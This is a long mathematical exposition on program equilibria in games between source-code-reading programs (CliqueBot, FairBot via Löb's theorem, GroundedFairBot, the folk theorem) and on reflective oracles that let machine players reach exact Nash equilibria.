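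They also showed that no such machine can guarantee any fixed chance of success. Suppose, for example, that a machine always succeeded at robust division with probability at least 1/4, and that it is given approximations of x and y that all look like 0. After some number of steps, nearly every run has either given up or printed an answer precise enough to fit at most one of the quotients 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The inputs could still turn out to have any of these quotients, so at least a quarter of the runs would have to succeed for each one. These five groups of runs hardly overlap, so together they would have to contain more runs than there are, which is impossible.

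Running the algorithm again, the usual remedy for a low chance of success, does not work here. The machine has to start printing its answer before it can determine whether the run will succeed, and it cannot change what it has printed.

The positive result also depends on the structure of finite games. Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl proved that no Las Vegas machine can find a zero of every continuous function that changes sign on an interval, a problem equivalent to finding fixed points of continuous maps in one dimension. Random bits therefore let a player solve finite games but not find fixed points of continuous responses in general.

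But the player still has to act. A machine needs only two binary digits on average to choose heads with a given probability, so it will usually put down its coin long before a wrong guess is detected. Waiting does not help, because a machine whose run has succeeded can never tell that it has. If the machine acts in the division game while x and y still look like 0 to within 0.001, its choice can lower its payoff by only about that much, but an approximate equilibrium already gives this kind of guarantee.

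Two players with separate random bits may also find different equilibria, for example in Nash's game with a penalty of 10. They can avoid this by running the same program on the same approximations of the payoffs with the same random bits, but they have to agree on all three before they play.

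## Can players that read each other's source code reach an equilibrium?

In the arguments so far, a program reads its opponent's code to predict the opponent and respond to it. A program can also use the code to make its own action conditional, for example by cooperating only with opponents that cooperate in return. Theorists study such programs using a game in which each player chooses a program, which then determines the player's action.

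A program game starts from an ordinary finite game, the base game. Each player submits a program that takes the other programs' source code as input and outputs an action of the base game, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program. Theorists either exclude programs that never stop or assign them a default action.

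*Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard. The economist Preston McAfee had already described programs that read each other's source code in 1984. Rubinstein included them in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept in 2004.

If the base game has an equilibrium without randomization, the program game has one with the same actions, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always plays the equilibrium action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of this game, so it is also a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation can be a program equilibrium too, even though it is not an equilibrium of the base game.

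### Comparing source texts

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all found the same program, now known as CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. By the recursion theorem, such a program can obtain its own text. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium. Neither program simulates the other, which avoids an endless series of nested simulations.

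However, both programs defect if one of the texts has an extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players must therefore agree on an exact text beforehand. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers this equilibrium too fragile to be likely in practice.

### Proving that the opponent cooperates

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. The program FairBot searches a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Spaces and wording no longer matter, because the proof concerns what the opponent does. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent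 can get a payoff of 4 against it. An opponent that cooperates gets 3 if FairBot can prove that it cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious, because each seems to need a proof about the other's proof search, which depends on a proof about its own, and so on. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let X be any statement. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

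The condition is hard to meet. Suppose X is "0 = 1". Then "if X is provable, then X is true" means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For two FairBots, let X be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument in roughly these steps:

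1. If a proof of X exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so X is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it. The system therefore proves "if X is provable, then X is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the apparent regress with one self-referring sentence. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then X is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two results it can prove X. By the theorem's assumption, X is then true. This establishes L. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves L, and from L it proves X.

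FairBot as described is not quite a computable player, because its search never ends if there is no proof. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only up to some length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even when the limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to formalize games between programs with limited proof searches.

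Whether two copies of a program cooperate can depend on what they try to prove. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld points out that the same logic applies with the two actions exchanged, so two copies of this program prove that they will defect, and both defect.

### Simulation that stops at random

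Oesterheld's own program, usually called the ε-grounded FairBot or GroundedFairBot, uses simulation instead of proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action.

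When two GroundedFairBots meet, each run starts a simulation with probability 1 − ε. The chain contains n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿε, so the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 1/ε runs if we also count the original. With ε = 0.05, the average is 19 simulations, or 20 runs in all. The innermost run cooperates and every other run copies the one inside it, so both players always cooperate.

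Suppose player 2 submits GroundedFairBot and player 1 submits a program that defects against it with probability d. GroundedFairBot simulates player 1's program with probability 1 − ε, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)d. The simulation uses different coin flips from player 1's actual run, so the two players' actions are independent. In this game, defecting gains player 1 1, and player 2's defection costs player 1 3. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

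3 + d − 3(1 − ε)d.

This is at most 3 when ε ≤ 2/3, the bound Oesterheld (2022) gives in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. A player who always defects gets 1.15 when ε = 0.05.

For other payoffs, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator, with T > R > P > S. Player 1's gain from defecting with probability d is d times

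(T − R) − (1 − ε)(R − S) + (1 − ε)d[(R − S) − (T − P)].

This expression changes linearly with d, so it is enough to check that it is not positive when d is close to 0 and when d = 1. The two conditions are

(1 − ε)(R − S) ≥ T − R and (1 − ε)(T − P) ≥ T − R.

For example, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Deterring occasional defection then requires ε ≤ 1/3, while deterring constant defection requires only ε ≤ 1/2.

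A small enough ε always satisfies the second condition, because R is greater than P. Some positive ε satisfies the first only if 2R > T + S, which means the players do better by both cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 7 instead of 5, a player would gain by defecting occasionally, however small ε was. CliqueBot and FairBot would still sustain cooperation, because neither cooperates with a program that sometimes defects.

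Oesterheld's 2022 note also shows that FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates unconditionally. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem FairBot can find the proof it needs that GroundedFairBot cooperates. CliqueBot and either of the other two programs defect against each other, except that GroundedFairBot occasionally cooperates unconditionally.

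### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz determined which payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium. The answer depends on each player's minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold the player to. Unlike in the earlier results on repeated games, the others may randomize here, so in Matching Pennies it is 1/2 instead of 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state the result as follows, for program sets restricted to avoid problems with halting. A list of expected payoffs, one for each player, is achievable in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

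- The players could produce these payoffs in the base game with independent mixed strategies.
- Each player gets at least their minimax payoff.

Theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. To achieve such payoffs, each program compares the other programs' source code with an agreed list. If it all matches, the program plays its part of the agreed strategies. If one player's code differs, the other programs hold that player to the minimax payoff, so no player gains by submitting a different program.

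In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, player 1 could cooperate with probability 0.6 while player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 then gets 3.4 and player 2 gets 1.8. Player 2 accepts this because player 1's program always defects if player 2 submits any other program, which would leave player 2 with at most 1.

Reading source code does not change the equilibrium payoffs in Matching Pennies. The payoffs always add up to 1 and each player's minimax payoff is 1/2, so both players get 1/2 in every program equilibrium. Either the programs or the players must still randomize, because if both programs were deterministic and always halted, then by the diagonal argument the loser could switch to a program that defeats the winner's.

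### What simulation can achieve

GroundedFairBot and similar programs achieve only some of the payoffs in the folk theorem, even with two players, partly because a single simulation may miss a player who rarely misbehaves. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the amount doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep everything or return $4.

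Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is 2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with 2 for always being fair. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 is fair in both, player 2's expected payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2. Player 2 can then submit "always be fair", and the two programs are in equilibrium.

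With three players, if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the simulations can multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, that probability is at most 1 in 19.

Sometimes one simulation is enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1, including itself, while each defector keeps 2. Let each program cooperate with probability ε and otherwise simulate one of the other two at random and copy it. If player 1 defects with probability q, each of the others defects with some probability p, where

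p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, so p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains q by defecting and loses 2p through the others' defections, so it has no incentive to defect if ε ≤ 1/3. This works because a defection punishes everyone, so no player needs to know who defected first. If a punishment must target one player, a program whose simulated opponent defects cannot determine whether that opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

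Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it removes numbers from the front of the list and runs all the programs, including itself, on the rest. With ε = 0.05 and a list that begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.02, every branch stops after at most two levels. Each program can therefore use a whole history of simulated rounds to identify the first defector. The programs need to store and reuse earlier results, because otherwise their expected running time is infinite for small ε.

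With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve any payoffs that the players could reach in the base game by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets more than the minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve all of these payoffs, as another example shows. Three pirates get 10 pieces of gold each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can take 14, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9.

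Suppose pirate 1 uses private random numbers to defect with probability 3/4. The other two simulate pirate 1 with their own random numbers, so each detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. The probability that both hire lawyers is therefore at most 9/16. Pirate 1 gets 9 if they both do and averages 13 otherwise, for an overall average of at least 10.75. The other punishment, defecting as well, is also too weak, because pirate 1 still gets 14.

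Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation, and never punish by running forever, cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers. The folk theorem holds without shared numbers if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Exactly which equilibria simulation can achieve in other games is still unknown.

### Who chooses the programs?

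In all of these equilibria, someone outside the base game has to choose the programs. CliqueBot only compares two texts, so the players who submit the programs have to consider whether cooperating is a best response. Each player's best choice of program depends on the programs the others choose, so this choice is itself a game. Duclaux and colleagues note that if the players choose from a finite set of programs, an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, possibly in mixed strategies. But the theorem does not tell the players how to find that equilibrium or agree on it, so the original question also applies to the choice of programs.

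The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that it is harder for players to agree on one. Suppose each player submits the text-comparing program for the 3.4 to 1.8 split that favours them. The submitted texts match neither agreed list, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. On AXRP, Oesterheld expresses mixed feelings about such theorems because they also allow outcomes barely better than the worst punishment. With shared randomness, the possible payoffs at least include every compromise between any two equilibria.

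A player also cannot avoid the problem by submitting a program that is best against every opponent, because no such program exists. Oesterheld describes one opponent, CooperateBot, that always cooperates, and another, which we can call Tester, that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. The best reply to CooperateBot is to defect, but Tester defects against any program that does so.

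| Player 1's program | Payoff against CooperateBot | Payoff against Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Defects against both | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperates with CooperateBot, defects against Tester | 3 | 4 |

No program can get 4 against both, because Tester responds to how a program behaves in a different match. The conflict does not depend on limits to computation, since both opponents are easy to predict.

FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with CooperateBot, which earns them 1 less than defecting would. Barasz and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, that, before cooperating, also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4, but then gets at most 1 against Tester. To choose sensibly between these programs, a player needs some idea of which opponents are likely.

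The equilibria also depend on how much the programs can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. If that information is the same whatever program the opponent submits, each program in effect chooses an action of the base game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

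The actions played in a program equilibrium need not be best responses to each other in the base game. When two FairBots cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3, but either would get 4 by defecting if the other still cooperated. Players that choose best responses to each other's actions, including those that use reflective oracles to do so, therefore defect.

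## How does a reflective oracle restore equilibrium?

A machine that tries to best-respond to another machine doing the same faces two obstacles. A predictor that always gives definite answers fails on a program that queries it about the program's own behavior and then does the opposite, and no approximation can confirm a tie. A reflective oracle overcomes both obstacles because it may answer at random exactly when there is a tie. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who use such an oracle to compare their actions play a Nash equilibrium.

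The idea comes from mixed strategies. Benya Fallenstein first worked it out for sentences of set theory in the post *Topological truth predicates* (2014). In a comment on that post, Christiano proposed a version for machines, which he and Jessica Taylor had developed in 2013. Taylor's *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria* (2015) announced a draft of the joint paper.

### Asking whether a probability exceeds a threshold

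The players are coin-flipping Turing machines that can also put queries to the oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a fraction from 0 to 1 and M is a machine that may use the same oracle. For now, suppose that M stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The query asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

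- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always returns 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability. For example, if M outputs the result of a fair coin flip, the oracle must return 1 for the threshold 0.4 and 0 for the threshold 0.6, but may return either for 0.5.

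Each call to the oracle is independent of the others, even when the query is the same. Without this rule, player 2 in Matching Pennies could make the same query as player 1, learn which side player 1 will play, and choose the other.

A machine can use these yes-or-no answers to approximate a probability by repeated halving, as Wyeth and colleagues describe. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and 9/32 produce the answers 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. These five queries show that the probability lies between 9/32 and 5/16. The machine never has to run M, so the method works even if M makes queries about that machine.

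### The liar machine

The test case is a machine L that queries the oracle about itself with (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 to this query with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is less than 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always return 1, so x = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If x is greater than 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability less than 1/2. The oracle must then always return 0, so x = 0, which is also a contradiction.
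- If x = 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which equals the threshold. The oracle may then answer at random, so x = 1/2 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. For other machines, the coin may be biased. If L used the threshold 0.3, the same reasoning would give 1 − x = 0.3, so the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.7.

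Some queries leave the oracle more freedom. Suppose a machine makes a query about itself with threshold 1/2 and outputs the oracle's answer. The oracle can consistently return 1 every time, return 0 every time, or flip a fair coin. So there are many reflective oracles, which matters later for games with several equilibria.

An oracle that reported exact probabilities would bring the paradox back. A programmer could write a machine that queries the oracle for the probability that the machine itself will output 1, then outputs 0 if the reported number is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Only one number can be correct, so the oracle has to report it every time, and the machine always gives the same output. The true probability is therefore 0 if the report is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is below 1/2, so the report is wrong in either case.

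With a threshold query, "yes" and "no" are both acceptable answers at a tie, so the oracle can vary its answer without being wrong. Christiano's original proposal also allowed the oracle to vary its answer. That oracle would report a number within 1/n of the true probability, and the number could be random. With n = 100, it could report 0.49 to the machine in the last paragraph half the time and 0.51 the other half. The machine would then output 1 with probability 1/2, so both reports would be within the allowed 1/100.

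Repeated halving doesn't restore exact reports either. When a machine searches for L's probability, the oracle answers the first query, at the threshold 1/2, at random. If the answer is 1, the search approaches 1/2 from above, and if it is 0, from below. Either way, the search converges to the correct value but never proves that the probability is exactly 1/2. Two different answers to the same query would prove a tie, but the oracle may give the same answer every time at some ties, so a machine can't rely on this test.

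### Why a reflective oracle exists

A consistent answer for one liar machine is easy to find, but a reflective oracle needs consistent answers to infinitely many queries at once, about machines that may query each other in any pattern. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such answers exist, using the same kind of argument that Nash used for equilibria.

Two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1 describe a candidate oracle. The first gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle returns 1. The second gives, for each machine, an estimate of the probability that it outputs 1. A machine partway through a run counts as a separate machine, so it has its own estimate. Together, the lists form one point in a space with infinitely many dimensions.

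A correspondence then assigns to each point a set of revised points, which must follow two rules:

- The revised answer to (M, p) is 1 if the old estimate for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, the revised answer can be any probability from 0 to 1.
- The revised estimate for M comes from M's next step. If M stops, the estimate is its output. If M takes an ordinary step, the estimate is the old one for the state it enters. If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, it is the average of the old estimates for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

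For the liar machine, let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, and let e be the estimate for L. The second rule gives e = 1 − x. The first gives x = 1 if e is above 1/2, x = 0 if e is below 1/2, and any x if e = 1/2. The only point in its own set of revisions is x = e = 1/2.

Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces guarantees such a fixed point for all machines together. The space is convex and compact despite its infinitely many dimensions. The sets of revised points are never empty, and they are convex because a tie allows every probability from 0 to 1. The graph is also closed. For example, if a sequence of estimates converges to a number above p, the estimates are eventually all above p, so the revised answers are eventually all 1 and their limit is 1.

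At the fixed point, the estimates must be correct for every machine that stops. By induction on the number of steps T, the estimate for a machine M is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most the probability that it does not output 0 within T steps. If M stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1 as T grows, so the estimate equals that probability. The first rule is then exactly the condition for the oracle to be reflective.

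The proof uses step-by-step estimates because true probabilities can jump as the oracle's probabilities change. Consider a machine that repeats a query until the oracle returns 1, then outputs 1. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1 on each query. The machine outputs 1 with probability 1 if x is positive, but runs forever if x = 0. Its estimate e must satisfy e = x + (1 − x)e, which forces e = 1 when x is positive but allows any e between 0 and 1 when x = 0. The graph of allowed estimates is therefore closed.

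This method also gives useful answers about machines that may run forever. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) defines the oracle using a crossing point c for each machine, which is at least the probability that the machine outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle returns 1 for every threshold below c and 0 for every threshold above c, and it may randomize only at c itself. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. Its c can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If c = 0.4, the oracle in effect treats half of the endless runs as if they had output 1. Leike and colleagues used a looser definition, which for this machine lets the oracle randomize at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5.

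The oracle can therefore choose at a tie, where a machine with only approximations could not. Its answers there come from the fixed point, which settles all the ties together so that they are consistent. The theorem gives no method for calculating these answers. Leike and colleagues note that the proof is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice, although they also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable.

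### A player that makes one query

To choose between two actions, 0 and 1, a player needs to know which has the higher expected payoff. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this comparison into a single query. Let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which is always possible after rescaling. The player writes a program E that works out what would happen under each action, and then outputs 1 with probability

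(payoff from action 1 − payoff from action 0 + 1) / 2.

The player queries the oracle on (E, 1/2) instead of running E, and takes the action that the oracle returns. E outputs 1 with probability (expected payoff from action 1 − expected payoff from action 0 + 1) / 2. This is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and equal to 1/2 if they are tied. In a tie, the oracle may return either action, and both are best responses. The player therefore chooses an optimal action exactly when the oracle is reflective on this query.

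For example, suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with payoffs of 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the player takes the $20.

A player with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the chosen action with the third, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, a reflective oracle could choose between rock and paper with equal probability, then choose scissors over that action with probability 1/3. Each action would then have probability 1/3, as the equilibrium requires.

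E can describe any world that a machine with the oracle can simulate, and it can first choose at random among several hypotheses about that world. Other players are programs that run in that world. Fallenstein and colleagues see this as the main philosophical benefit. Classical game theory starts with a list of players and treats them differently from everything else, whereas here an opponent is an ordinary part of the environment, like a rock or a cloud.

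### Several players

Now let n players choose in this way, each with two actions. Player i's comparison program Eᵢ runs the other players' programs to get their actions, then calculates player i's payoffs from each of its own two actions. The other players' programs contain the text of their own comparison programs, which run player i's program. The recursion theorem allows programs to refer to each other in this way. The references don't lead to endless simulation, because each player's program makes one oracle call and stops, so Eᵢ gets an action immediately when it runs player j's program.

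Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these players are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their n queries. Let sᵢ be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to player i's query, which is also the probability that player i takes action 1. When Eᵢ runs the other players' programs, the oracle's answers are independent of those in the actual game but have the same probabilities. Eᵢ therefore compares player i's two actions against the strategies that the others actually use. Reflection requires sᵢ = 1 if action 1 is better and sᵢ = 0 if action 0 is better, and allows any sᵢ if they are tied. These are also the conditions for sᵢ to be a best response, so the oracle is reflective on all n queries exactly when every player's strategy is a best response to the others.

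In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. As before, player 1 plays heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. E₁ then outputs 1 with probability

(q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q.

Player 1's query therefore asks whether player 2 is more likely to play heads than tails. For player 2, who wants the coins to differ, E₂ outputs 1 with probability

((1 − p) − p + 1) / 2 = 1 − p.

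Suppose q is above 1/2. The oracle must then always return 1 to player 1, so p = 1. Player 2's queried probability, 1 − p, is therefore 0, so the oracle must always return 0 to player 2. This gives q = 0, a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out q below 1/2, so q = 1/2. The oracle randomizes for player 2 only when 1 − p is exactly 1/2, so p = 1/2 as well. Under every reflective oracle, both players therefore choose each action with probability 1/2, although neither program contains an instruction to randomize.

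The opponent D from the diagonal argument no longer wins. Let R be a player 2 that uses the oracle in this way. D runs R's program and copies the coin it produces, to match R's coin. But D's run of R makes a separate call to the oracle, so D copies only R's probability of heads, r. R queries the oracle about a probability that equals 1 − r, as the liar machine does, so r = 1/2. The coins match half the time, and R plays a best response to D.

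The oracle also gives exact equilibria that the ramps could only approximate. In the biased version of Matching Pennies, player 1 gets 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. With player 1's payoffs halved to keep them between 0 and 1, the queried probabilities are (3q + 1)/4 for player 1 and 1 − p for player 2. Both equal 1/2 only at p = 1/2 and q = 1/3, which is the exact equilibrium. The oracle has to return heads to player 2 with probability 1/3, because at any other value player 1 would strictly prefer heads or tails.

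Fallenstein and colleagues compare these constraints to what the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best choice given the evidence that the player is taking it. If opponents predict each other accurately in Matching Pennies, a player who settles on heads has evidence that the opponent will exploit heads and would rather play tails, while a player who settles on a coin flip has no such reason to change.

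### Which equilibrium do the players reach?

If a game has several equilibria, different reflective oracles produce different ones. Benya Fallenstein writes that the question of which equilibrium the players reach "gets outsourced to the oracle." Suppose both players get 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. Player 1 then queries the probability q, and player 2 queries p. Depending on the oracle, both players choose heads, both choose tails, or each flips a fair coin.

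Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs can arise in this way. By a stronger form of their existence theorem, one can fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance and still make it reflective on all the others. To obtain a particular equilibrium, one can fix the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and use the theorem to obtain the remaining answers. The oracle is also reflective on the players' queries because their strategies are best responses to each other.

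Two players with the same reflective oracle always play parts of the same equilibrium, even in Nash's game with a penalty of 10, whereas machines that each compute an equilibrium separately may not. But the shared equilibrium may be a bad one. If the oracle flips a separate fair coin for each player in that game, both players average −4.5, although they could have had 1 each.

The players also defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the earlier payoffs divided by 4, cooperating earns 1/4 less than defecting, whatever the opponent does. If action 1 is cooperation, the queried probability is (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8, so every reflective oracle returns 0 and both players defect. Benya Fallenstein confirmed this in reply to a reader and added that it was not meant as an advantage.

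This result depends on the comparison program Eᵢ replacing player i's action while leaving the other programs unchanged, even if one of them is an exact copy of player i's program. Philosophers call this causal decision theory, because it counts only what an action causes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such agents can cooperate with a copy of themselves, and they reach a different kind of equilibrium.

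### From equilibria back to oracles

A reflective oracle produces Nash equilibria, and its answers can also be derived from Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of n queries whose machines call the oracle only on queries in the same set, at most B times each. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, and the game's equilibria give suitable answers to all n queries.

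The game has one main player for each query, and the probability that this player takes action 1 becomes the probability that the oracle returns 1. For a query (M, p), action 0 gives the main player a payoff of p, and action 1 is designed to give an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. In equilibrium, the main player therefore takes action 1 if that probability is above p, takes action 0 if it is below p, and may mix if the two are equal.

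M may make the same query several times and receive independent answers. A main player acts only once and can supply only one answer, so the game adds B copy players for each main player. For example, suppose M makes the query (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². Here B is 2, and the main player's payoff for action 1 is 0 if both copies take action 1, and 1 otherwise.

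Each copy player has to use the same probability as its main player. An auxiliary player enforces this by playing a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy:

- The copy player gets 1 if it takes the same action as the auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise.
- The auxiliary player gets 1 if it takes the same action as the main player and the copy player does not, and 0 otherwise.

Let the main player take action 1 with probability x and the copy with probability y. The auxiliary player then gets x(1 − y) from action 1 and y(1 − x) from action 0, a difference of x − y. If y < x, the auxiliary player takes action 1, so the copy's best response is also action 1. This gives y = 1, which contradicts y < x. If y > x, the same reasoning gives y = 0, another contradiction. Therefore y = x in every equilibrium.

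The game has n main players, nB copies and nB auxiliary players, for a total of n(2B + 1). The example has one query and two calls, so it needs five players. The main player must be indifferent in equilibrium, so 1 − x² = 1/2 and x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. A reflective oracle may therefore have to answer a query with an irrational probability, even though the machine is very simple and the threshold is rational. The original liar machine needs only three players, and its equilibrium gives x = 1/2.

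For such a finite set, Nash's theorem is enough to prove that consistent answers exist, without the infinite-dimensional theorem. Any algorithm that finds equilibria can also find these answers by solving the corresponding game. The payoffs are rational, so an algorithm can approximate an exact equilibrium as closely as needed. Two players of Matching Pennies who use the oracle need only two queries with one call each, and that game has six players.

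But the construction does not cover all queries at once. A machine that queries the oracle about a randomly chosen program could make any of infinitely many queries, so no finite set containing that machine meets the first condition. The general theorem still needs the infinite-dimensional argument.

### Games with many rounds

Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games that may go on forever. In each round, all players act at the same time, then each receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A player may see only part of what happens, and wants to maximize its expected discounted rewards. A machine can simulate the rules of the game. The oracle's queries also include a history, so a player can ask how likely a machine is to choose an action after particular events.

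For player i, the rules and the other players' strategies form a single environment. Given programs for the rules and these strategies, an algorithm can construct a program that uses the oracle to approximate the probability of each observation and reward. Player i can then estimate the value of an action, which is the expected discounted reward from taking it and playing optimally afterwards. As with the earlier ε-best responses, player i can make this estimate as precise as needed by looking far enough ahead.

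Future ties don't interfere with these estimates. The larger of two numbers varies continuously with both of them, so player i can estimate the value of its best future action without determining which action that is. But in the current round it has to act, and no estimate can reveal which of two tied actions to take. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use the oracle a second time. Player i constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

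(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

puts it to the oracle with the threshold 1/2, and takes the action that the oracle returns. Values, like payoffs, lie between 0 and 1 here, after dividing by the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

This gives an exact best response to any environment that the oracle can approximate, including every computable opponent in a discounted game. Some of those opponents have no computable best response, so a reflective oracle must supply information that no ordinary machine can compute.

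For an equilibrium, every player has to respond optimally to strategies that are themselves optimal responses. The recursion theorem makes it possible to write the programs. Player i's program does the following in each round:

1. It obtains the texts of all the players' programs, including its own.
2. From these texts and the rules of the game, it constructs the program that compares the values of its two actions after the current history.
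3. It puts this comparison program to the oracle and takes the action that the oracle returns.

These players use each other's texts only to construct queries to the oracle, unlike the programs that simulated each other forever. The recursion theorem lets the players' programs refer to each other, and the oracle supplies probabilities consistent with those references. Wyeth and colleagues describe the result informally as "everyone assumes everyone else is playing a best response to this strategy profile."

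The comparison programs finish their calculations with probability 1, even though they depend on the oracle, whose answers about a program are certain to be accurate only if that program stops. This isn't circular, because the extended definition gives every machine a crossing point whether or not it stops, and repeated halving can always approximate that point. Because the comparison programs stop, their crossing points are their true probabilities.

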